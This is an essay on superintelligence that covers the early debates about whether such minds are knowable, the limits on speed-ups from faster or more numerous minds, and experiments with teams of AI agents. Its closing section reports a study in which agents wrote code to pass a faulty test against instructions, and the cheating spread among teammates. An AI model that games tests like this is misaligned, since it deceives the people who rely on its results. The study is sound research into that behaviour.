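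Vinge had compared the coming gap to the one between a human and a goldfish. In his reply to the comments, he admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson's view. His intuition was still that superhuman minds would be unknowable, but over the previous five or ten years he had found a more level-headed picture increasingly plausible. In this picture, the self-aware part of a superhuman might be no deeper than a person, but with extraordinarily good "intuition" drawn from a vast amount of unconscious processing. Such a being might tell people its conclusions but be unable to explain them.

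In his post *Singularity*, Hanson (1998) was mostly satisfied that Vinge didn't mean "unknowable" literally. He found it hard to object to Vinge's more careful phrase, "qualitatively less understandable". That phrase is much weaker than the goldfish comparison, because it allows for partial understanding.

Even insects have something like a partial understanding of humans. In a 1998 post to the list, Finney pointed out that butterflies avoid people as they do other large animals, while lice and cockroaches thrive among us. Their instincts deal well enough with the few human behaviours that matter to them. He thought people might likewise predict some simple things about posthumans while missing most of what went on in their minds.

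### Knowledge beyond us

Three days after his first post, Bailey (1998) argued in *Strong vs Weak SIs and the Incomprehensiblity Issue* that the difference between strong and weak superintelligence depends on whether some knowledge is forever beyond human grasp. Only a strong superintelligence could reach such knowledge, if it exists. But people could never recognise it as knowledge, so Bailey asked why they should believe in it, except out of misplaced humility.

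Bailey then imagined a superintelligence doing something that makes no sense to anyone. It might be acting on knowledge that humans can't have, or on ideas that people will understand after another 200 years of research. It might also be a weak superintelligence that "has lost its marbles". Bailey thought that people would have only their faith in the machine to guide them.

Dennis Roberts replied a few days later that a strong superintelligence would differ from us in the quality of its perception and might start out ignorant of the facts. He compared the problem to explaining blue to a blind person. But a blind physicist can learn about wavelengths and use an instrument to tell blue light from red, so she can check whether a sighted person has named the colour correctly, even without the experience of seeing blue.

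This suggests a better answer to Bailey than faith, because people can often check a result without understanding the method behind it. If a machine designs a drug, doctors can see whether patients recover even if nobody can follow the biology. A machine that had gone mad would presumably fail such tests repeatedly. In his reply to the comments, Vinge made the related suggestion that after superintelligence arrives, people might be able to attain any goal that they can state and whose success they can measure objectively.

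He accepted that this was too strong, because the physicist Michael Nielsen had given examples of clear goals that would stay out of reach. One was Succinct Circuit Value, the problem of working out the output of an enormous circuit from a short description of it. An ordinary computer can in principle solve any case if it runs for long enough, but it provably can't do so efficiently. Nielsen wrote that even modestly large cases would take too much time and memory to solve in practice. A superintelligence would therefore also be unable to do some things in practice that it could do in principle.

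People can't check every kind of answer. In *Forms of Superintelligence*, Bostrom speculates that people have made such slow progress on the "eternal problems" of philosophy because the human cortex is badly suited to them. He compares the most celebrated philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs. Philosophers have no agreed test for a correct answer, so if a machine produced an answer to one of these problems and nobody could follow its reasoning, Bailey's puzzle would still apply in full.

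### Direct and indirect reach

In 2014 Bostrom drew a distinction that helps with Bailey's original question. A system's direct reach is roughly what it can do with its present abilities, while its indirect reach also includes whatever it could do by first developing new ones. Colonising other galaxies is far beyond humanity's direct reach, but Bostrom places it within our indirect reach because we could in principle use our present abilities to develop the ones we would need.

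Bostrom argues that speed, collective and quality superintelligence all have the same indirect reach, because each could in time create the other two. Humans share that reach if we can eventually build a superintelligence. But the three forms are closer to one another than we are to any of them, because each could create the others faster than we could create any of them.

The answer to Bailey is yes by this standard, but the standard is very easy to meet. People could match a superintelligence by building one and letting it do the work. Allsop's molecules would also qualify, since they eventually produced people who might build one. A standard that ranks loose molecules equal to Einstein is not much use for comparing minds, so the real disagreement is about direct reach.

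Bostrom thinks it likely that only a superintelligence could solve some intellectual problems, however many unenhanced humans worked on them. These problems would have many interdependent parts and no intermediate steps that people could check separately. They might also require concepts too deep or complicated for present-day humans to discover or use effectively. He suggests that some kinds of art, strategy and scientific breakthrough might qualify, but admits that we can't clearly see what all these problems are.

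Bostrom describes problems of this kind as beyond the direct reach of lesser minds "for all practical purposes". The qualification matters because, as he concedes in a note, people can run any program by hand. Doing so takes a program, paper and patience, but no new technology. With unlimited time, human direct reach would cover every computable problem for which someone supplied the program, and the distinction would matter little. The distinction therefore needs a time limit. Bostrom doesn't give one, but an ordinary lifetime would be more than strict enough. At his figure for the brain's processing speed, a person who did one operation a second for eighty years would simulate about 25 billionths of a second of human thought.

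## Speed: what a faster mind gains and what it must wait for

A faster mind can finish tasks that would take a person more than a lifetime, even if it never has a thought that a person couldn't have. Bostrom expected machines to have a very large speed advantage because electronic components are much faster than biological ones.

### Fast parts and fast thoughts

AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints a comparison of brains and computer hardware from Bostrom's 2014 book. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor runs at about two billion cycles a second, ten million times faster. Nerve fibres carry signals at 120 metres a second or less, and light can carry them between processors about 2.5 million times faster. Signal speed also limits size. For any two parts of a brain to exchange a signal and a reply within ten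 milliseconds, a biological brain can be at most about 60 centimetres across, while an electronic one could be as big as a dwarf planet.

Bostrom wrote in 2009 that an artificial neuron can run a million times faster than a real one. An artificial mind wouldn't necessarily think that much faster, because the brain makes up for its slow neurons by using billions of them at once. Bostrom estimated that anything the brain does in under a second can't take much more than a hundred sequential steps, but a vast number of neurons may be active at each step. A computer may need many cycles to do the work of one step.

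*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, allows for this by supposing that a thousand transistor operations replace one neural event. Transistors switch billions of times a second and the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times, so the machine would still be at least ten thousand times faster. But this assumes enough hardware to handle all the neurons at once. A computer that can barely run a mind in real time would need a thousand times as much processing power to run it a thousand times faster.

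Nobody knows how much computing power it takes to run a human brain in real time. Bostrom estimated 10¹⁷ operations a second and Moravec 10¹⁴. In a 2005 postscript, Bostrom added a third figure of about 2 × 10¹⁹, based on the Blue Brain project, which aimed to simulate brain tissue in much finer detail. How fast a computer that powerful could run a brain depends on how much of the biology matters for thinking. It would run one in real time if all that detail is needed, 200 times faster if Bostrom's first estimate is right, and 200,000 times faster if Moravec's is.

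Bostrom's 1998 route to weak superintelligence was to wait while hardware kept doubling in speed. A thousandfold speed-up takes ten doublings (2¹⁰ is 1,024), or 15 years at 18 months each. He noted that the latest data suggested a doubling every 12 months, which would cut this to ten years.

Extra computing power doesn't necessarily make an AI think faster, though. In 2000 Bostrom pointed out that a new IBM supercomputer would get its power mainly from having many processors rather than much faster ones. Adding processors speeds up a mind only if its work can be split among them. Bostrom thought brain-like computation would split well, so this limit may not matter until every neuron has its own processor. After that, only faster hardware would help.

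The same hardware could run more minds instead of a faster one. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, a thought experiment about AI companies, supposes that an AI researcher needs a fifth of an Nvidia H100 chip to work at human speed and about ten of the chips to work 50 times faster. Those ten chips could run 50 researchers at human speed, or somewhat more, because running them slower is more efficient.

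### A thousand times faster

A mind running at a thousand times human speed would do about 2.7 years of thinking in one day. Between Friday evening and Monday morning it would have nearly seven years to work on a problem. But an hour's meeting with a human colleague would feel almost six weeks long, and it would wait about 19 years for a one-week experiment to finish.

Even at the speed of light, a signal takes 67 milliseconds to reach a computer 10,000 kilometres away and return, which the fast mind would experience as more than a minute. According to *Superintelligence 5*, Bostrom suggested in 2014 that such a mind might cope partly by being tiny or virtual. Events in a virtual world could keep pace with its thoughts, but a virtual laboratory can only produce results that follow from what its programmers put in.

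In the passage that AI Impacts reprints, Bostrom notes that brains tire after a few hours and begin to decay after a few decades of subjective time, while microprocessors do not. If an upload copied its original closely enough to age too, an eighty-year life would last 29 days at a thousand times normal speed. Unless someone altered it, the upload might not live to see the results of a six-week experiment.

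### How much faster the work gets done

Suppose a project takes one unit of time at ordinary speed, and a share f of that time is thinking. If thinking speeds up s times, that part shrinks to f/s. The rest, 1 − f, stays as it was. Dividing the old time by the new gives the speed-up of the whole project:

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Engineers call this Amdahl's law. However large s becomes, S can never exceed 1/(1 − f).

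| Share of thinking (f) | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | 1,000 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 9.9 | 91 | 500 | 1,000 |

If waiting takes up a tenth of the project, a mind that thinks ten times faster gets more than half of the greatest possible speed-up. For a mind a thousand times faster, doubling its speed would increase the speed-up by less than 0.5 per cent, but halving the waits would almost double the speed-up.

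Suppose a human would spend 90% of a year-long project thinking and the rest waiting (f = 0.9). A mind a thousand times faster would finish the thinking in about eight hours but would still have to wait 36.5 days, and that wait would feel like a century to it.

Pure mathematics is an obvious candidate for a high f. In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, Duraisamy (2025) estimated that maybe 90% of the bottleneck there is deep thinking and routine mathematical labour, so AI might deliver a decade of progress in a year. His estimate may be too low, since the laboratory is, as he says, a whiteboard and a laptop, and a computer can check some proofs in milliseconds. Very little waiting remains if mathematicians rely on such checks, but if colleagues have to read and understand each proof before anyone builds on it, progress is limited by how fast they can do so.

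Biology has a lower f, and many of its delays have nothing to do with cells. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* lists legal agreements between universities, approvals for access to protected genomic data, hiring, visas and peer review, all of which can take months or longer. Training a scientist to work independently takes years. These delays are good reasons to doubt that AI assistants will greatly speed up a human laboratory. But a fast mind that did the research itself wouldn't need to hire or train anyone. Universities could also decide to approve things faster, though no such decision would change how long a cell takes to divide.

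A faster mind may also have to wait for the feedback it needs to learn. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) draws on research into human expertise, which found that people improve with practice only when they get good feedback. Chess masters, mathematicians and weather forecasters get it, but intelligence analysts often never find out whether they were right. A chess program can play against itself as fast as it can compute, but a weather forecaster running a thousand times faster than a human would still have to wait until tomorrow, about 2.7 years of its own time, to learn whether today's forecast was accurate.

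### Max More's objection

In his 1998 comment on Vinge, Max More granted that weak superhumanity would probably follow easily from human-level AI, but he doubted that it would change much. He argued that a superfast human intelligence would still have to do experiments, wait for the results, and get slower minds to cooperate. Its imagination and its ability to handle long chains of reasoning would also be limited. He thought a few such minds would make little difference to the world, while millions working together would bring impressively swift improvements but no radical break.

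The formula accounts for the waits but not for the limits on imagination. If a mind would never come up with a certain idea, increasing s won't help. Finney similarly doubted whether an average person could ever arrive at relativity. The limit on long chains of reasoning seems less firm, because people already follow very long proofs by writing down each step, and a faster mind would have time for far more steps.

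A fast mind could arguably avoid waiting for an experiment by simulating it instead. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* describes a firefighter picturing where to attach a rescue harness, and what forces it would put on the person, before trying it. It also cites the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting contest in which the best amateurs, the "superforecasters", did better than professional intelligence analysts with access to classified data. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and lower is better, the superforecasters scored 0.25 in the first year, against 0.37 for the other participants. They were more accurate about events 300 days away than the others were about events 100 days away.

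These people had no special access to the future, so careful thought had evidently made up for some of the missing information. One of their main techniques was to break a question into the things that would make the answer yes or no and weigh each one. They didn't simply think faster, but a mind with years to spend on each question could do much more of this analysis.

Simulation doesn't remove the need for measurements. Meteorologists have few observations compared with the number of ways the atmosphere can vary, and small errors in those observations grow over time. For many kinds of prediction, looking further ahead requires exponentially more measurements, which no amount of thinking can supply. But according to the paper, people may be nowhere near these limits. That seems right for political forecasting, where the superforecasters found so much room for improvement, but it helps little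 with an experiment on a material nobody has studied.

Another reply is that a fast mind would choose its experiments better. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine each employee replaced by 30 digital copies that each thought 30 times faster than a human. This would give the company 900 times as much thinking, while computing power for experiments grew only at its usual rate.

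The researchers guessed that AI progress would be 2 to 20 times faster, but they were very uncertain. If the whole 900-fold increase counts as speed, the formula gives f between about 0.5 and 0.95. Most of the researchers named the time experiments take to run as the main constraint, and one said there was already a backlog. The interviewers found the researchers through their own professional networks.

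They disagreed most about how much better the experiments could get. One thought a few experiments produce most of the value, so the copies might pick more of the valuable ones. Another expected a significant gain from avoiding experiments that work as planned but answer a misguided question. A third thought many people already choose experiments well, and that noise in the data limits how much better anyone could be. The copies could also end failing experiments early and watch the others constantly.

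Amdahl's law leaves no room for any of this, because it assumes that extra thinking can't replace any of the waiting. Economists use a more flexible formula:

S = ((1 − f) + f·s^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here f is the weight on thinking, and ρ (a negative number in these examples) measures how easily thinking can replace experiments. Setting ρ to −1 gives Amdahl's law again, and values closer to zero allow more replacement. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers ρ = −0.4, a value based on a 2014 estimate for labour and capital in American manufacturing. AI software progress could then be at most about 6 times faster. With f = 0.5, the formula gives a limit of 5.7, compared with 2 under Amdahl's law. With f = 0.9, the limit rises from 10 to about 316. The limit is therefore very sensitive to ρ, but there is no good estimate of ρ for AI research, and the manufacturing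 estimate is a weak substitute.

A fast mind could also run many experiments at once. Ten one-week experiments take ten weeks in sequence but one week side by side, provided there is enough equipment and none depends on another's result. Forethought's interviewees said that small AI experiments mostly take as long as the code takes to write, so faster programmers could test many more ideas. But some methods work only at large scale. One researcher gave the example of training on human feedback, which improves GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may not improve the much smaller GPT-1 and GPT-2.

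Developers also can't try everything at once. *Parallelization constraints*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers a model with ten trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Even if each could take only two values, there would be 2 to the power of ten trillion possible models. Developers therefore have to train step by step, and running a different experiment on a second computer doesn't shorten the first. So More's objection about waiting is strongest where each experiment depends on the result of the one before.

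### How fast current systems are

Language models produce text in tokens, which average about three-quarters of an English word. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026 and already has a successor. The *GPT-6 Astra* page from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, puts the model's output at 45 to 49 tokens a second, or about 2,000 to 2,200 words a minute. An adult reads roughly 240 words a minute and types perhaps 40, so Astra writes about nine times faster than people read and more than 50 times faster than they type.

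Other leading models are somewhat faster. Artificial Analysis measured Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at up to 69 tokens a second. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives 52.8 tokens a second for Claude Opus 5, which also has a fast mode that is about 2.5 times faster. In that mode it would produce nearly 6,000 words a minute, about 150 times typing speed. This is still far below the ten-million-fold difference in speed between neurons and processors. In the time Astra takes to produce one token, a 2 GHz processor completes more than 40 million cycles.

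Writing speed is a poor guide to how soon a model finishes a task. Users can set how much effort Astra puts into reasoning, and Artificial Analysis tested each setting on a set of tasks in areas such as office work, coding and science:

| Effort | Score | Tokens per second | Seconds before the answer begins | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 49 | 3 | 3.1 |
| Medium | 52 | 46 | 6 | 6.6 |
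| High | 55 | 48 | 37 | 8.0 |
| Extra high | 55 | 47 | 97 | 9.4 |
| Maximum | 57 | 45 | 200 | 19.2 |

Output speed hardly changes between settings, but the maximum setting takes six times as long as the lowest because the model writes much more before it finishes. Most of the improvement comes by the high setting, and going from there to maximum adds 11 minutes but only two points. The quickest model in Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models*, GPT-6 Luna at low effort, averages 0.6 minutes per task, but Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest scores.

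Models also differ in how much they write to get the same result. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Astra used about 27,000 output tokens per task at maximum effort, while Claude Fable 5.1 used 78,000 for the same score. Fable generates tokens about one and a half times as fast, but that doesn't make up for writing nearly three times as many.

A wrong answer can take as long as a right one, so the time needed to get a correct result also depends on accuracy. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports simulated timings on OSWorld 2.0, a test in which models operate a computer. Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. If these scores are treated as success rates, and a user could spot each failure and try again with the same chance of success, a correct result would take about 55 minutes on average with Astra and 114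 with Sol. The time needed to spot failures would add to both figures.

Newer models aren't always quicker. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that at maximum effort Opus 5 takes over 36 minutes per task in a test of professional work, while the older Opus 4.8 takes 24. Opus 5 does better work, using an average of 103 passes. These timings don't show how much faster a model is than a person, because that would require timing people on the same tasks to the same standard.

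Developers can also speed up the parts of a task that aren't thinking. Alongside Astra, OpenAI updated the software its models use to operate a computer. Together, the new model and software finish tasks 1.9 times faster than before on Mind2Web, a test of using websites.

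## Number: what many minds can do that one cannot

Computing power that can't make one mind any faster can still run more minds. AI developers routinely train a model once and then run as many copies as their hardware allows. A university that wants a second physicist, by contrast, has to spend years training someone else, who will know different things and have different talents.

### Copying a trained mind

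Bostrom pointed out in 1998 that if one AI has mastered a field, others can load its program, or the strengths of its neural connections, and immediately perform just as well. He concluded that the achievements of artificial intellects are "additive" in a way that human achievements mostly aren't.

Ten copies of an excellent chemist can do ten times as much chemistry, but together they have no more knowledge or skill than the original did. To make one mind that is both an excellent chemist and an excellent lawyer, engineers would have to combine parts of two AIs, and Bostrom thought this would depend on how modular the AIs were. Developers of language models have mostly avoided the problem by training one model on every subject.

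Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital minds that grow with computing power. An AI can take in and produce information faster, think faster and hold more in its working memory, all of which would help even a single mind. The other three matter more for large numbers:

- An AI can move to another computer, or run on several at once.
- Operators can copy an AI exactly, including its memories, and can start, pause and resume copies as they need them.
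- Copies can share what they have learned. If they are nearly identical, they can even pool the raw adjustments that learning makes to their connections.

Sharing has limits, because an AI that studies a record of another's decisions can't always learn from it how to make such decisions itself.

Genewein and colleagues also estimate how quickly the supply of computing could grow. Over the past decade, a dollar bought about 1.5 times as much computing each year and spending on hardware grew about 2.5 times a year. Better algorithms also cut the computing needed for a given result to about a third each year. Multiplying the three factors gives

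1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

They round this down to tenfold growth a year in "effective compute". At that rate, after ten years developers could run ten billion copies for every one they can run today, which is more than the human population.

This would require spending on hardware to rise about 9,500-fold (2.5¹⁰), which seems out of reach. A more cautious estimate assumes that spending stays constant and the cost of running a given AI falls fourfold each year. That would still allow about a million times as many copies after a decade, and a job that costs $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000. But Genewein and colleagues warn that more advanced AIs may each need much more computing power, and that developers may use much of the added computing power for research.

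They find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level AIs, each running orders of magnitude faster, would amount to superintelligence. Their definition compares an ASI with large groups of human experts, so the claim seems almost certain for work that can easily be divided. But the example adds speed as well as number, so it doesn't show what number would achieve by itself.

### Many attempts at one problem

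The simplest way to use many copies is to give them all the same problem and let them work separately. Suppose each copy has a probability p of solving it. All k copies fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If one copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding, 1,000 copies have about a 63% chance, and 10,000 copies are almost certain to succeed.

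| Chance for one copy | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies | 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

These gains require that p is above zero, that the copies do not share their errors, and that someone can recognise the right answer.

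A language model gives almost any text some probability, so p is rarely exactly zero, but it may be far too small to matter. A program that types letters and spaces at random has about one chance in 10¹⁴³ of producing a particular sentence of 100 characters, and no realistic number of copies would make success likely. The same reasoning applies to Finney's doubt that an average person could ever arrive at relativity. A billion average people would also fail if each had no chance, but if each had one chance in ten million, a country of 60 million would almost certainly contain someone who would succeed.

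Copies of one model have had the same training, so they probably have many of the same blind spots. Suppose there is a probability q that a blind spot stops every copy from solving the problem. The formula then becomes

success = (1 − q) × (1 − (1 − p)^k)

With q = 0.4, no number of copies can raise the chance above 60%. With five approaches whose blind spots were unrelated, all five would be blocked only about 1% of the time (0.4⁵), and the limit would rise to 99%. Beyond a certain point, a new approach helps more than any number of extra copies. But AI systems tend to have similar ideas, so approaches with unrelated blind spots may be hard to find.

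Recognising the right answer is easy when a program can check every step of a proof. In other fields the check may be unreliable. Suppose it accepts every right answer but also 1% of wrong ones. If one attempt in a thousand is right, the check will accept about ten wrong answers for every right one, and more attempts won't improve that ratio.

### Ten minds or one mind ten times faster

Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 5* compares number with speed using the example of someone looking for a fact on the internet. A person ten times faster would find it in a tenth of the time. Ten people searching at the same time would be only a bit quicker than one, unless they found a clever way to complement each other.

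Grace gave three reasons why more speed is usually better than more minds. A group needs a task that people can split up, its members have to spend time communicating, and none of them finishes their own part any faster. She inferred that a comparably fast single mind could do anything a group can, at least as well. For example, a mind ten times faster could do the work of ten colleagues by spending six minutes of every hour on each one's job.

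The one exception she could think of was that people in a group often have different knowledge and approaches. But she didn't count this as an advantage of groups in general, because a single fast mind could also try different approaches at different times. Her argument seems right for copies of one model, since ten copies have no more variety than one fast copy prompted in ten ways. It is less convincing for people. A fast chemist would have time to learn law, but might never notice an assumption that a lawyer would question at once. Different minds could therefore do better than a single faster one when the obstacle is something the faster mind would overlook.

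A group can also have an advantage in memory. Someone who does ten jobs in turn has to remember all ten, and a language model can consider only a limited amount of text at once, called its "context window". Genewein and colleagues suggest that a group of specialised AIs could get around this limit by giving each AI a manageable part of the problem. A single model could take notes instead, but it would have to keep rereading them.

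### The cost of working together

If everyone in a group of n people talks to everyone else, the number of pairs is

n(n − 1) / 2

Ten people make 45 pairs, 100 make 4,950, and 10,000 make almost 50 million. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), the computer scientist Fred Brooks used this growth in pairs to help explain why adding programmers to a late software project makes it later. Newcomers also need training, which takes time from people who already know the project.

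Organisations reduce the number of conversations by having people report to managers, but information can get lost or delayed on the way up. Genewein and colleagues think AI groups could have fewer layers, because AIs can communicate much faster than people. An AI chief executive might be able to talk to every employee.

Able people don't automatically form an able group. In 2010 the psychologist Anita Woolley and colleagues tested 699 people in groups of two to five on tasks such as puzzles, brainstorming and negotiation. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, and a single statistical factor accounted for more than 40% of the variation. The members' average intelligence predicted this factor only weakly, as did the intelligence of the cleverest member. Groups scored higher when members were good at reading emotions and shared the talking more evenly. However, Timothy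 Bates and Shivani Gupta found in 2017 that individual IQ explained most of the differences between groups in their own studies, so the importance of the other qualities is disputed.

Large groups may also do a different kind of work. In 2019 Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. They counted a work as disruptive if later authors cited it without also citing the earlier work it built on. Small teams tended to produce more disruptive work, while large teams tended to develop existing ideas. Team size may not be the cause, because people may assemble large teams when an idea is ready for development. But the finding is still a reason not to assume that a hundred times as many researchers would have a hundred times as many new ideas.

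### Experiments with teams of agents

Researchers can run much better controlled experiments on AI agents, which are language models that act over many steps, for example by searching the web or running code. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team. In one, the agents worked separately and a program simply joined their answers together. In the other three, the agents debated as equals, worked under a coordinator, or did both. The researchers tested 260 combinations of model, team and task, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

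The teams had the same tools and instructions as the single agents and the same total computing budget, so their members had to share what a single agent could spend alone. The table gives the change in success compared with a single agent:

| Task | Worst team | Best team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | −35% | +9% |
| Office tasks | −11% | +6% |
| Using a command line | −19% | +2% |
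| Fixing software | −15% | −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −70% | −39% |

In financial analysis, a single agent went through news, company filings and other sources one after another and didn't cover enough of them. A team could divide the sources among its members. In Minecraft, each step depends on the one before. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and crafted the wall. A team had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, although every agent could already see the inventory. Only the agent that did the crafting was needed.

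Teams generally did worse than a single agent on tasks where the single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time. Mistakes also spread further when nobody checked them. Kim and colleagues measured errors by the extra work that coordination failures caused, and found that they grew 17.2-fold when agents worked separately and 4.4-fold when they had a coordinator. The number of failed tasks grew only about 1.1- to 1.3-fold.

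Giving a team and a single agent equal computing makes the comparison fair, but people often use a team precisely because it can use more. t3n's *Das Claude-Kollektiv*, a German article from 2025, describes an Anthropic research system in which a lead agent hands parts of a question to other agents. The system did over 90% better than a single agent in Anthropic's internal tests, but used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. Anthropic attributed the improvement mainly to the additional computing the team could apply to one question.

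Agents can share programming work, despite the losses in software repair. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 copies of Anthropic's model Claude wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a processor. They produced 100,000 lines of code in nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of $20,000, and the compiler can build the core of the Linux operating system. Writing a compiler involves enough work to divide among 16 agents, whereas a single repair may involve only a few lines.

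But large software projects keep creating new connections between their parts. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team had agent swarms of different sizes spend 12 hours building a fantasy game, and reports that coordination gets much harder when agents depend on one another. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that efficiency changes nonlinearly as agents are added, and suggests that structured coordination can limit the overhead.

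### A shared map for Fermat's Last Theorem

Agents working on a proof can avoid many of these problems. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any n above 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote out a simplified version of his proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Anthropic reports that they took 11 days and used about six billion output tokens. Mathematicians had expected the work to take years. The proof has 13 million lines and uses about 29,500 intermediate theorems.

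Several earlier attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. Anthropic then moved them to Prove2Me, a platform built with help from DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University. Prove2Me has a shared map of theorem statements and the links between them. Agents used the map to decide what to prove next, and they could rely on a statement without studying its proof. As a result, they needed to talk to each other much less.

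The agents also checked each other's work. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, agents usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, and they caught several false ones early this way. On the third day, one agent found an error in another's reasoning, and the second agent gave up its planned route. People sometimes commented on priorities, but the only mathematics they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem.

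This was close to an ideal task for a large group. Wiles's proof showed how to divide the work, and Lean could recognise a correct proof. Even so, there is a limit to how much more agents could help. Let W be the total work in agent-hours, n the number of agents, and L the time needed for the longest chain of steps that must follow one another. The project then takes at least

max(W/n, L)

Adding agents reduces W/n but not L. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) reports that 1,000 agents formalised the theorem in 30 hours in November. The number of agents had grown at least tenfold, from dozens to 1,000, but the work went only about nine times faster. The agents also ran a newer model, so the larger number of agents can't explain all of that speedup.

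### Ten thousand agents and a disputed proof

The Fermat project translated an existing proof, but in September 2026 OpenAI used a much larger group to find a new one. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move, and for about 90 years mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth flow could develop a "singularity", where its speed grows without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for answering this question, one of its Millennium Prize Problems. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that a singularity can form when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, which is one of the versions of the problem the institute accepts.

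A group of about 10,000 agents working at the same time found the proof 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first agents. Translating it into Lean took another 17 hours. The agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens on this problem. A single agent writing 45 tokens a second, about the speed of GPT-6 Astra, would take more than 90 years to write that much.

OpenAI coordinated the 10,000 attempts rather than running them independently. It asked some groups to prove that flows always stay smooth and others to prove that they can break down, and encouraged varied approaches. Meanwhile, nearly 100 agents spent about 50 hours on the Euler equations, which leave out the fluid's internal friction, and found a singularity with no outside force. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them the Euler result. It also used its coding tool Codex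 to collect each group's most useful insights and pass them on, and the group that found the proof had received this help. In the formula, OpenAI was raising p as well as k.

It is hard to know how much the number of agents mattered, because OpenAI switched to a better-trained version of its model partway through and people decided which problem should get more agents. A fair test would give a hundred agents the same model and the same hints. The Euler result suggests that they might get quite far.

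The proof also led to a dispute over credit. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been using AI to work on related problems with Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee. The night before OpenAI's announcement, they published singularities for three sets of equations, including the Euler equations with an outside force. According to Hindustan Times' *Prof, OpenAI spar as headway made in Millennium Problem*, Buckmaster said that OpenAI took up Navier–Stokes only after hearing of his work, and that it twice asked him to drop Alpöge as a co-author. Sébastien Bubeck, the OpenAI researcher he named, called the allegations "false and inflammatory".

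OpenAI says it began work after hearing rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and later realised the rumours were related to Buckmaster and Alpöge. It recognises the pair's priority on Euler with an outside force. It denies that its researchers or agents saw any of their work before publication, and says the proofs differ significantly. It thinks anonymised data from their use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but can't rule this out.

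The dispute affects what the result shows about the advantage of using many agents. Even a rumour can be a valuable hint, because it suggests a problem is ready to be solved. Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem* reports that both sides used the same broad approach, which Buckmaster said almost nobody else was working on. He also said that a mathematician and a language model could now do all of his project's work in a month. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, thought the pair were close enough that solving the full problem looked feasible. A few people with AI had therefore come quite close without 10,000 agents.

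Understanding AI also argues that if companies routinely raced to finish other people's work, mathematicians would have to keep their early results secret. They would then lose some of the benefits of having many minds in a field.

Cost may soon be less of an obstacle. Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* reports OpenAI's estimate that a similar effort would have cost a customer $15 million. If the cost fell by three-quarters each year, as in Genewein and colleagues' cautious estimate, the same effort would cost about $14 after ten years.

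### Errors that spread

The formula for repeated attempts also applies to failures. If each agent has a 7% chance of cheating on a task, a team of 16 has a 69% chance of including at least one that cheats, and a team of 100 almost certainly includes one. The others may then copy it.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty, so correct code would fail it. They could submit correct code anyway or report the fault, but the instructions forbade them to write code just to pass the faulty test. When agents worked alone, 7% wrote such code. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat labelled "accepted", 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

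Rejecting the cheats didn't solve the problem. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them still cheated. Vaid suggests that an "accepted" label acts as permission and even a rejected cheat shows other agents how to pass the test.

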